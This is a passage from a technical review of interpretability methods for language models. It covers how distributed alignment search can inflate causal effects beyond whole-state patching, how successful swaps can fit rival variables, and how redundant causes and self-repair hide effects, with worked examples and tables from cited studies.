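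Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. On new prompts from RAVEL, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so. A direction can generalize and still be inflated, because a push that works the same way on every input also works on new ones. The excess became less common when the test sentences had a different construction, mainly because the direction lost much of its effect. On one such test set, the median effect fell to 0.45 T.

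The comparison of losses is stronger evidence than either control. The prompts, network and initial directions were the same for each loss, so confounds in the data can't explain why only some losses overshoot.

### What happens inside the network

At earlier layers, researchers have to measure G separately for each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for 78 tasks in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at those 16,489 sites was 0.14 T.

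One of their examples is a film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B completes with "great" or "terrible":

- Base: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is"
- Source: "I thought this movie was vile, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is"

At layer 10, copying the entire activation at the verb moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the direction that DAS had learned moved it by 0.86 T. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that almost all the information about sentiment passes through the verb at this layer. Both figures are averages over 100 pairs, half of which go from a negative review to a positive one. In one training run, the direction moved the answer by only 0.03 T on that half, so it didn't change the sentiment consistently.

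Much of the additional effect comes from changes in attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Let a be the gradient of the verb's score with respect to the activation over the verb. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by a · Δ, and a swap along d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), which is the earlier formula with a in place of w. If a · Δ is zero, copying the whole activation leaves the score unchanged to first order, but a swap along a direction that mixes a and Δ can still raise it. If 1% of the last token's attention is on the verb, raising the verb's score by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 increases this to 50%, which gives the contents of the activation over the verb much more influence on the answer.

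To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. At the verb, the effect of the DAS direction fell from 0.86 to 0.09 T. Over all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect. Attention accounted for much more of the DAS effect on negative-polarity words such as "any" than on subject–verb agreement.

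The first-order formula is less reliable here than at the readout. Its predictions ranked sites by their excess only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 sites, DAS exceeded the largest effect the formula allows, mostly through attention. But the measured excess doesn't depend on the formula, because it compares two swaps at the same site.

The choice of target matters inside the network too. Training DAS with squared error toward T left its effect a median of 0.09 T above G, nearly as far above as with cross-entropy, because most single sites don't produce an effect of T on their own. Training with the same loss toward the site's own G brought the effect close to G. An excess can also occur without training. The difference between class averages had 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but a direction halfway between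 the two had 2.11 times.

CDAS has the same limitation as the squared error with target T, because its target is the output of the complete source run, regardless of what the chosen site contributes to that output. Of 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no reliably positive effect, CDAS still produced a significant effect at 3,720. With cross-entropy, the number was 4,300.

### What CausalGym's ranking measures

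Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" should continue with "any", while the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" should continue with "some". For each method, they took the most effective part of the sentence at each layer and averaged the effects over layers. DAS scored highest in every model. In Pythia-1B it scored 10.74, compared with 3.66 for the next-best method, a linear probe.

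They suspected that DAS led partly because it was trained on the model's output, so they added control tasks with arbitrary answers. In these, the swap had to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead of the appropriate word. *Selectivity* is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. In Pythia-1B, selectivity was 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. The table gives some of the published figures for the 31-million-parameter model.

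| Task | Effect: whole activation | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Selectivity: whole activation | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "any" or "some" | 2.09 | 5.16 | 2.04 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.88 |
| "him" or a full stop, after "I know that/what the uncle grabbed" | 4.14 | 8.87 | 4.17 | 3.00 | 3.29 | 3.04 |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 2.44 | 5.82 | 2.22 | 2.63 | 2.75 | 2.63 |

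On the "any" or "some" task, DAS had about two and a half times the effect of the whole activation but a third of its selectivity. The probe was close to the whole activation on both measures.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks, but not the two named in the table. When they corrected it and reran five model sizes on those 19 tasks, the effects of the probes and of the difference between class averages rose to roughly that of the whole state. Only DAS, which is trained to increase the effect, consistently exceeded the whole-state effect. Its effect on the median task was still 1.9 to 3.7 times as large.

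DAS might also have had more effect than whole-state patching because it found better sites. But when the CausalGym experiments were rebuilt in six models, whole-state patching had about as much effect at the sites where DAS did best as at its own best sites. DAS therefore led because its effect exceeded what the network itself produces at those sites, not because it chose better ones.

Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1B passes the negation in "No athlete that…" from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this path. But DAS also had a large effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, between 1.1 and 1.4 T, after the network had already moved the information to later words. Whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06 T there.

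Some published effects above 100% are unreliable. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that swapping a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4B produced 109.8% of the total effect, where patching the whole state produces exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and obtained 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true effect may not exceed that of the whole state.

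Before this work, researchers mainly worried about methods that are too flexible. Arora and colleagues found that DAS has an effect even in a newly initialized model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function, almost any causal model can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. Restricting the map to linear functions seemed to help. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to perfect IIA on indirect object identification only after the model had learned the task. But intervening on a single direction is already linear, so this restriction doesn't prevent the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe.

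### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to whole-state patching at the same site. Because a network may need information from two places at once, they use a more generous version of the whole-state effect, G*. It is either the effect of the site alone or the effect it adds when they also copy another part of the sentence at the same layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs. The check has three steps:

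1. Measure G* and its uncertainty. At the readout, G* is simply T.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is reliably above zero but G* is not, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the swap with attention frozen. They call this set of measurements the *route test*. The sites where G* is reliably positive make up the network's route. A site is *off-route* for a direction if the direction has a significant effect there but whole-state patching does not. The table shows the results of the test for DAS directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects given as multiples of T.

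| Site | e | G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very" in another prompt, layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

The last two sites are off-route. The effect at "very" mostly remains when attention is frozen, so attention isn't the only way to produce an effect that the whole activation lacks. The effect at "very" is also unusually large compared with the other off-route sites. The median effect across all 4,300 was 0.04 T, and nine in ten were below 0.43 T.

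For each test pair, the check needs at most five runs with a swap and no further training. It is more informative than IIA when both methods change nearly every answer. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both had an IIA of 100% in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS had the larger effect, so IIA could not show this difference.

### A correctly sized effect can come from the wrong direction

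The check measures only the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass it. In the example with w = (1, 1), swapping along (0.707, 0.707) has an effect of exactly 1, the same as swapping the whole activation. But it changes the activation by (0.5, 0.5), although the two runs differ only in the first number. The disputed direction in the toy network with three hidden units also matches the whole-state effect exactly, so it would pass. If researchers train a direction to match G, a ratio near 1 shows only that the training worked.

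An excess also doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence for their residual-stream direction, from the heads that write to it and the heads that use it. Wu and colleagues would interpret a well-supported excess as evidence of latent structure in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave this question open, since their comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, which both sides can accept.

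The comparison also covers only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and its measurements inside the network cover only single directions. G* adds at most one other part of the sentence, so it can miss information that the network uses only in combination with several other parts. The additivity result applies to orthogonal subspaces but not to sparse autoencoder features or non-linear maps, although researchers can still compare those methods with whole-state patching.

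A more basic limit is that whole-state patching copies every variable at the site, so it fails RAVEL's test of preserving other attributes. Its effect is therefore not always the right target for an intervention on one variable. In the toy network that answers questions about cities, the answer about the capital of France depends on a + b, the country number plus the capital number. Copying the whole activation from Paris into the run on Milan adds (1, 1) and raises this sum by 2. A faithful change of country copies only a and raises the sum by 1. Training a single direction to match G would select (0.707, 0.707), which copies both numbers.

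## When a successful swap fits more than one variable

In the toy network that answers questions about cities, researchers can't tell from the answer "France" whether a swap copied only the country or both numbers. Even when a swap has an effect of the right size and leaves the activation looking natural, they may have changed a different variable from the one they named.

### Two hypotheses and the pair that separates them

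Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with the letter of the right option. The base prompt asks for the color of a banana and offers "A. yellow, B. green", so the answer is "A". Researchers train a subspace with DAS and claim that it holds the *position* of the right option, first or second. The subspace might instead hold the *letter* the model is about to output.

If the subspace encodes position, the swap should produce the letter that the base prompt gives to the option in the source's position. If it encodes the letter, the swap should produce the source's letter.

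| Options in the source prompt | Result if the swap changes the position | Result if the swap changes the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A. yellow, B. red | A | A |
| A. red, B. yellow | B | B |
| X. red, Y. yellow | B | Y |

The first two sources fit both hypotheses. If every prompt labels its options A and B, a subspace that holds the letter will have an IIA of 100% for the position, no matter how many such prompts are tested. One source with other labels is enough to separate the hypotheses.

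The score also depends on how many such pairs the test contains. If they make up 10% of it, the wrong hypothesis still scores 90%, although it fails on every pair that could have refuted it.

Mueller and colleagues built pairs like these into MIB. Its multiple-choice tasks treat the position and the output letter as separate variables, and the source prompts change the order of the options, the letters, or both. Their addition example also separates the carry from the sum of the last digits. The base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=". Swapping the carry should give 32, as before, while swapping the sum of the last digits would replace 12 with 7 and give 37.

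### Negation

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how language models handle negation. Each prompt states one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model answers whether the claim is true, false or unknown. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

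Their causal model first checks whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim. If so, it compares their *polarities*, meaning whether each sentence affirms or denies the event. Write p = +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one, and m = 1 for a matching event and 0 otherwise. The answer depends on

r = m × p_assumption × p_claim

where 1 means true, −1 false and 0 unknown. The product of the two polarities is the *relative polarity*.

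In this example, the base prompt has two affirmative sentences that describe the same event, so the answer is "true". The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts after a swap from three matching sources.

| Source | Its own answer | Swap changes the assumption's polarity | Swap changes the claim's polarity | Swap changes the relative polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assumption is negative | false | false | true | false |
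| Only the claim is negative | false | true | false | false |
| Both are negative | true | false | false | true |

No single source separates all the hypotheses, so Doan and colleagues tested each subspace on several kinds of pair and reported the lowest IIA among them to keep a high average from hiding a failure. At the last token of the claim, the score in Qwen3-8B was 70% for the assumption's polarity, 88% for the claim's polarity, 91% for event matching and 99.9% for relative polarity. At the token just before the model answers, the scores for the assumption's polarity and the claim's polarity fell to 15% and 13%, while relative polarity stayed at 99%.

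They also checked whether the model depends on these subspaces. They replaced a subspace's coordinates with those from randomly chosen examples, and did the same for a random subspace of the same size (64 dimensions). At the claim's last token, disrupting the learned polarity subspaces lowered accuracy by 36 to 50 percentage points more than disrupting random ones, across the two models. But this control can't show which variable a subspace encodes. In Qwen3-8B, just before the answer, disrupting the subspace trained for the assumption's polarity lowered accuracy by 53 points more than disrupting a random one, even though that subspace had failed the identity test with a score of 15%.

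The table's columns for relative polarity and the source's own answer are also identical, so these pairs can't show whether the subspace holds a comparison of polarities or just a decision between "true" and "false". Separating the two requires a source whose own answer is "unknown". The researchers ran this test with sources in which no assumption matched the claim. The results are for Qwen3-8B at the claim's last token.

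| Source | Same relative polarity as the base: answer stays | Opposite relative polarity: answer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Events match | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Events do not match | 11.0% | 99.9% |

Swaps from non-matching sources usually changed the answer even when the relative polarity was the same, so they weren't copying that variable. The likely reason is that the training data included non-matching sources with the opposite relative polarity but none with the same one, so DAS could succeed by reversing the answer whenever the source didn't match. Someone who tested only opposite polarities would wrongly conclude that relative polarity transfers almost perfectly from non-matching sources.

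For matching events, the study also rules out another variable, the presence of the word "not". The subspace was trained only on "did not", but swaps still worked at least 98% of the time when the other sentence used "failed to", which contains no negation word.

### Inputs on which the hypothesis holds

Separating pairs are easy to design when the rival hypothesis is known. When it isn't, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, from May 2026, describes a way to look for rivals by examining which swaps succeed and which fail. The researchers swap every pair of inputs in a sample in both directions and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

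The first example is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a logic task whose answer is true if P and Q are both true, or if R is true. At one site, DAS found a subspace for the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. "P and Q" was almost always false in one of the groups and almost always true in the other, so the subspace was not a noisy version of the answer variable, even though the IIA made it look like one.

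That is what one would expect if the subspace held only R. Suppose P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time, so "P and Q" is true for a quarter of the inputs. A swap of R then has these success rates:

| "P and Q" in the base and the source | Share of pairs | Swaps that give the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 9/16 | 100% |
| True in both | 1/16 | 100% |
| True in only one | 6/16 | 50% |

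The expected IIA is 10/16 + 3/16 = 81%, close to the measured figure. A different variable would therefore produce about the same score that seemed decent for the final answer.

The researchers then made "P and Q" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated P from Q. The result favors the rule "(P and Q) or R" over "(P or R) and (Q or R)". The two rules give the same answer for every input, so no one could tell from the model's ordinary behavior which one it uses.

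A second example concerns how Gemma-2-2B finds information in a list. The prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asks who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs were linked, and the well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features could select new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded, so the boundary of the well-explained group wasn't just a product of the original sample.

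High success within a group can be trivial, though. In the logic task, every answer is true when "P and Q" is true, so swaps within that group would succeed even if they did nothing. The same applies to the paper's language subspace for cities. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities, where a swap should leave the answer as "English". The subspace failed mainly on swaps that had to replace one language with another.

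### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

So far the rival variables have been things the network might plausibly encode. A flexible enough search can go further. DAS rotates the activation, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, called an *alignment map*. Its theorem that any algorithm can then be aligned perfectly with any network rests on five assumptions:

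- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example illustrates why this works. The map splits the activation for "17+25=" into the carry and everything else. After the swap, the inverse map receives a carry of 0 together with everything else about "17+25=". Since the inputs can all be told apart, and some activation leads to the output "32", the map can be built to return that activation. The map then does the calculation that the researchers attribute to the network.

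The assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers prove that the second almost surely holds for newly initialized transformers that compute with exact real numbers. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, because some output layers can't produce every word.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train one. The first task, on which DAS was introduced, was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the two comparisons are no longer stored separately there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%. But for an algorithm whose variable copied the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were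 too small.

They then used language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. The variable was the order of the names, which could be either "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with the 31 and 70 million parameter models. The alignment with untrained models, mentioned earlier, was perfect at all four sizes, even though untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

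### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

One reply is to test the map on inputs unlike its training data. In a further experiment, the test set used names that weren't in the training set, and the non-linear map's IIA was low. This result is useful because a map that does the computation in place of the network has to learn it from examples. But the result isn't conclusive, because the same maps had generalized to new prompts that used names from the training set.

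Another response is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, their success depended on whether the model had learned the task. The researchers see this as intuitive support for linear encoding but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The researchers advise using linear maps if there is separate reason to think the variable is linearly encoded.

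*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews what such reasons might be. On its account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is allowed, so researchers have to defend their choice of class. One reason to choose linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. Another is that many studies of language models have found variables this way, though this evidence is weaker because the studies assumed linearity from the start. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a non-linear code, in which a symbol's identity sets the direction of a vector and its position sets the length. According to the paper, no causal variable with a non-linear code was known in a pretrained large language model as of August 2025.

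Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linearity doesn't rule out false matches either. They consider the false claim that a subject's gender determines the number of an English verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Suppose an ordinary model has a direction that controls the verb's number, and we add a neuron that records gender but connects to nothing downstream. We can write the activation as (gender, number), where gender is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model outputs "is" when number is negative and "are" when it is positive.

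Let the base be "The man next to the counter", with activation (−1, −0.5), and the source "The woman next to the counter", with (1, −0.5). Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 gives

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

and the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives "is". Every swap between a man and a woman therefore matches the false claim.

This resembles the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, but it differs in two ways. First, the model uses the direction that changes the output on ordinary text, so a search for unusual activity may miss it. Second, the swap links two unrelated concepts, whereas theirs used a disconnected copy of the same concept. An easy test in this case is to leave the gender unchanged. Without a swap, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", contrary to the claim. Sutter and colleagues also found such *parasite features* when they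 trained linear maps on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a thorough enough search would leave only one explanation. The researchers trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

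The researchers tested two such algorithms against the network and found 159 ways to map their variables onto its neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Starting from circuits instead, they found 85 that reproduced the network's behavior exactly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so there are hardly any new input pairs left to try.

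Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

Méloux and colleagues treat two mappings as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That may be too strict, because a network can contain two working copies of a variable. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to reconcile. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. They also consider a pragmatic answer, which accepts several explanations if each predicts the network's behavior and helps to control it, but gives up the claim to have found the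 one algorithm the network runs. This is roughly how they read Wu and colleagues' defense of DAS.

### What steering, erasure and DAS each support

When one intervention fits several hypotheses, adding different interventions helps only if one keeps track of what each of them tests. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, do this for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They found the direction by training probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

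Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its error rate on 617 new questions from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, a difference of 9.1 points. Steering along random directions, or along directions at right angles to the probe's, changed the error rate by less than one point. So the probe's direction can influence how often the model is right, but the result doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses for this.

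Cho and colleagues next erased the direction and measured how well a probe could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested, where 0.5 is guessing. They call the direction necessary for detection, but the detection here is done by the probe. They also point out that removing one direction is always enough, in theory, to defeat a linear probe for a property with two values. Erasure therefore can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

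Only the DAS experiments varied the number of dimensions. Swaps worked best with one to five dimensions and less well with 32 in four of the five models. The researchers conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. A more cautious reading is that five are enough to change the prediction. The decline at 32 was small, from 0.916 to 0.894 in Qwen2-7B, and may be due to overfitting in the larger subspace. DAS may also have found a dormant pathway or inflated the effect.

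None of the three methods establishes that the variable is correctness. When the researchers applied the TruthfulQA probes to another dataset, HaluEval, AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. The TruthfulQA direction may therefore represent something that correlates with correctness on that dataset, such as whether an answer repeats a popular misconception. Training on several datasets combined gave directions that transferred much better in instruction-tuned models, but the researchers ran the causal tests only on the kind of data they had used to find the direction.

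### Certifying a score

Even when the test pairs are well chosen, researchers usually run a limited number of swaps, look at the result and decide whether to continue. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds for this situation. The first step is to state which inputs and which interventions the score is an average over. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, a standard bound says that the measured score is within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ when

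n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, an error of at most five percentage points takes 738 swaps, and an error of at most one point takes 18,445.

This bound doesn't hold if researchers keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that hold for every sample size at once, so researchers can stop at any time. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needs far fewer samples. For a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, it took 102 samples to certify that patching recovers at least 90% of the behavior on average, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version. Researchers can also sample likely failures more often and then reweight the results so that the average still refers to the original set of interventions.

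The choice of that set can decide the outcome. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed on 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but each supports a claim only about the swap rate used to measure it.

Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. It can certify that a score is high, but not that the hypothesis being scored describes the network. In the banana example, if every prompt labels its options A and B, the same swaps would give the same certified IIA for the position and the letter.

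## Faithful interventions that leave the output unchanged

An intervention can also work as intended inside the network and leave the output unchanged. In the toy network that answers questions about cities, copying only the country, France, into the run on Milan did not change the "no" to whether the city is the capital of France, because a "yes" also requires the city to be a capital. Null results are harder to interpret when either of two variables is enough to produce the same output.

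### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a network outputs "true" if A is true or B is true, and both are true in the base run. Researchers set A to false and leave B alone. A now has the intended value, B has kept its own, and the network applies its usual rule, so the intervention is faithful. The output is still "true". Whether a change to A matters depends on B:

| A and B in the base run | Output | New value of A | Output after the intervention |
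|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | false | true |
| true, false | true | false | false |
| false, true | true | true | true |
| false, false | false | true | true |

Only base runs in which B is false can show whether the network uses A. If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, a random source differs from the base in A half the time, and B is false in half the bases. Swapping A should therefore change the output for only a quarter of the pairs, so an intervention that does nothing has an IIA of 75%. Researchers should choose bases with B false and sources with the opposite value of A, and score those pairs separately.

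An intervention can remove a real cause of a network's output and still leave the output unchanged. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to the theory of causation behind these experiments. In the philosopher David Lewis's definition, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing just one does not prevent it, so experiments that remove one cause at a time miss both.

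### Corrupting and restoring

Two prompts often differ in several variables at once. Say that A and B are both true for one prompt and both false for the other. Researchers can *corrupt* the first run by copying A from the second, or *restore* A in the second run by copying it from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. Corrupting shows whether A is necessary for the output, and restoring shows whether it is sufficient. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the output changes as follows:

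| Intervention on A alone | A or B | A and B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt (both start at 1) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Restore (both start at 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two effects an interaction:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction is −1 for "or", +1 for "and", and 0 for the sum. The effects of restoring and corrupting each attention head in GPT-2 Small were measured on indirect object identification, using corrupted prompts with no repeated name. Restoring the output of one Name Mover Head raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. This head ranked first among all heads when restored but 12th when corrupted. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite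 pattern, with almost no effect when restored alone.

The choice of source prompts also matters. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, corrupting and restoring gave similar rankings. But four heads that help track the repeated name dropped out of the top 26, probably because both prompts contained a repeated name, so those heads had little difference to transmit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the two tests to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 Small. They classified a connection as "or" if only the restoring test detects it, as "and" if only the corrupting test does, and as additive if both do. Removing one "or" connection hardly changed the output. The "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which fits with those heads being interchangeable copies.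 The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps, so if one keeps more than the other, some additive connections end up in the wrong class.

An intervention that simply damages the network can look like a partial restoration, because the corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the logits of the individual answers.

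### A second copy of the variable

A network may store a city's country over two tokens and use both copies. If either is enough, changing one has no effect. The direct test is to change both:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

In the "or" example this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect is in the term that single interventions miss. Finding such effects is difficult because there are so many combinations to test. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers therefore usually need a hypothesis about which components do the same job before they can test them together.

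Joint interventions can also have misleadingly small effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads pushed the output toward the right answer when the circuit was intact, and corrupting them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was corrupted, they pushed the output toward the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

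### Later components that compensate

A second copy of the changed variable has the same value before and after the intervention. Other components change their output when an earlier component changes, which offsets part of the effect. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It doesn't make an intervention unfaithful, because the later components depend on the changed variable, and a faithful intervention allows such components to change with it.

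McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared two quantities:

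- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
- The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the later layers recompute.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage can spread. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suggested as the cause.

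*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary training text. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

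Some of this requires no other component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number S that grows with the activation's size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, and dividing by the smaller number S′ enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication.

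### Freezing the later components

To detect compensation, researchers repeat the intervention while holding later components at their base-run values. If the effect grows, those components were offsetting it. This test doesn't reveal a second copy of the information, because the copy keeps its base-run value whether or not it is held there.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this to the indirect object circuit, where Wang and colleagues had identified three Name Mover Heads and eight backups. Removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

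One proposed way to find unknown backups is to measure each head's effect with the main heads present, measure it again with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms, where the increase agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

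The label "backup" may cover several kinds of component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the documented backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were corrupted, so these look more like parallel contributors. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were corrupted, as one would expect if it were compensating for them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and changed the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict by varying amounts. They write the amount as λ, where 1 leaves a neuron unchanged, −1 gives it its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the original verdict then roughly follows a straight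 line:

contribution = c + γλ

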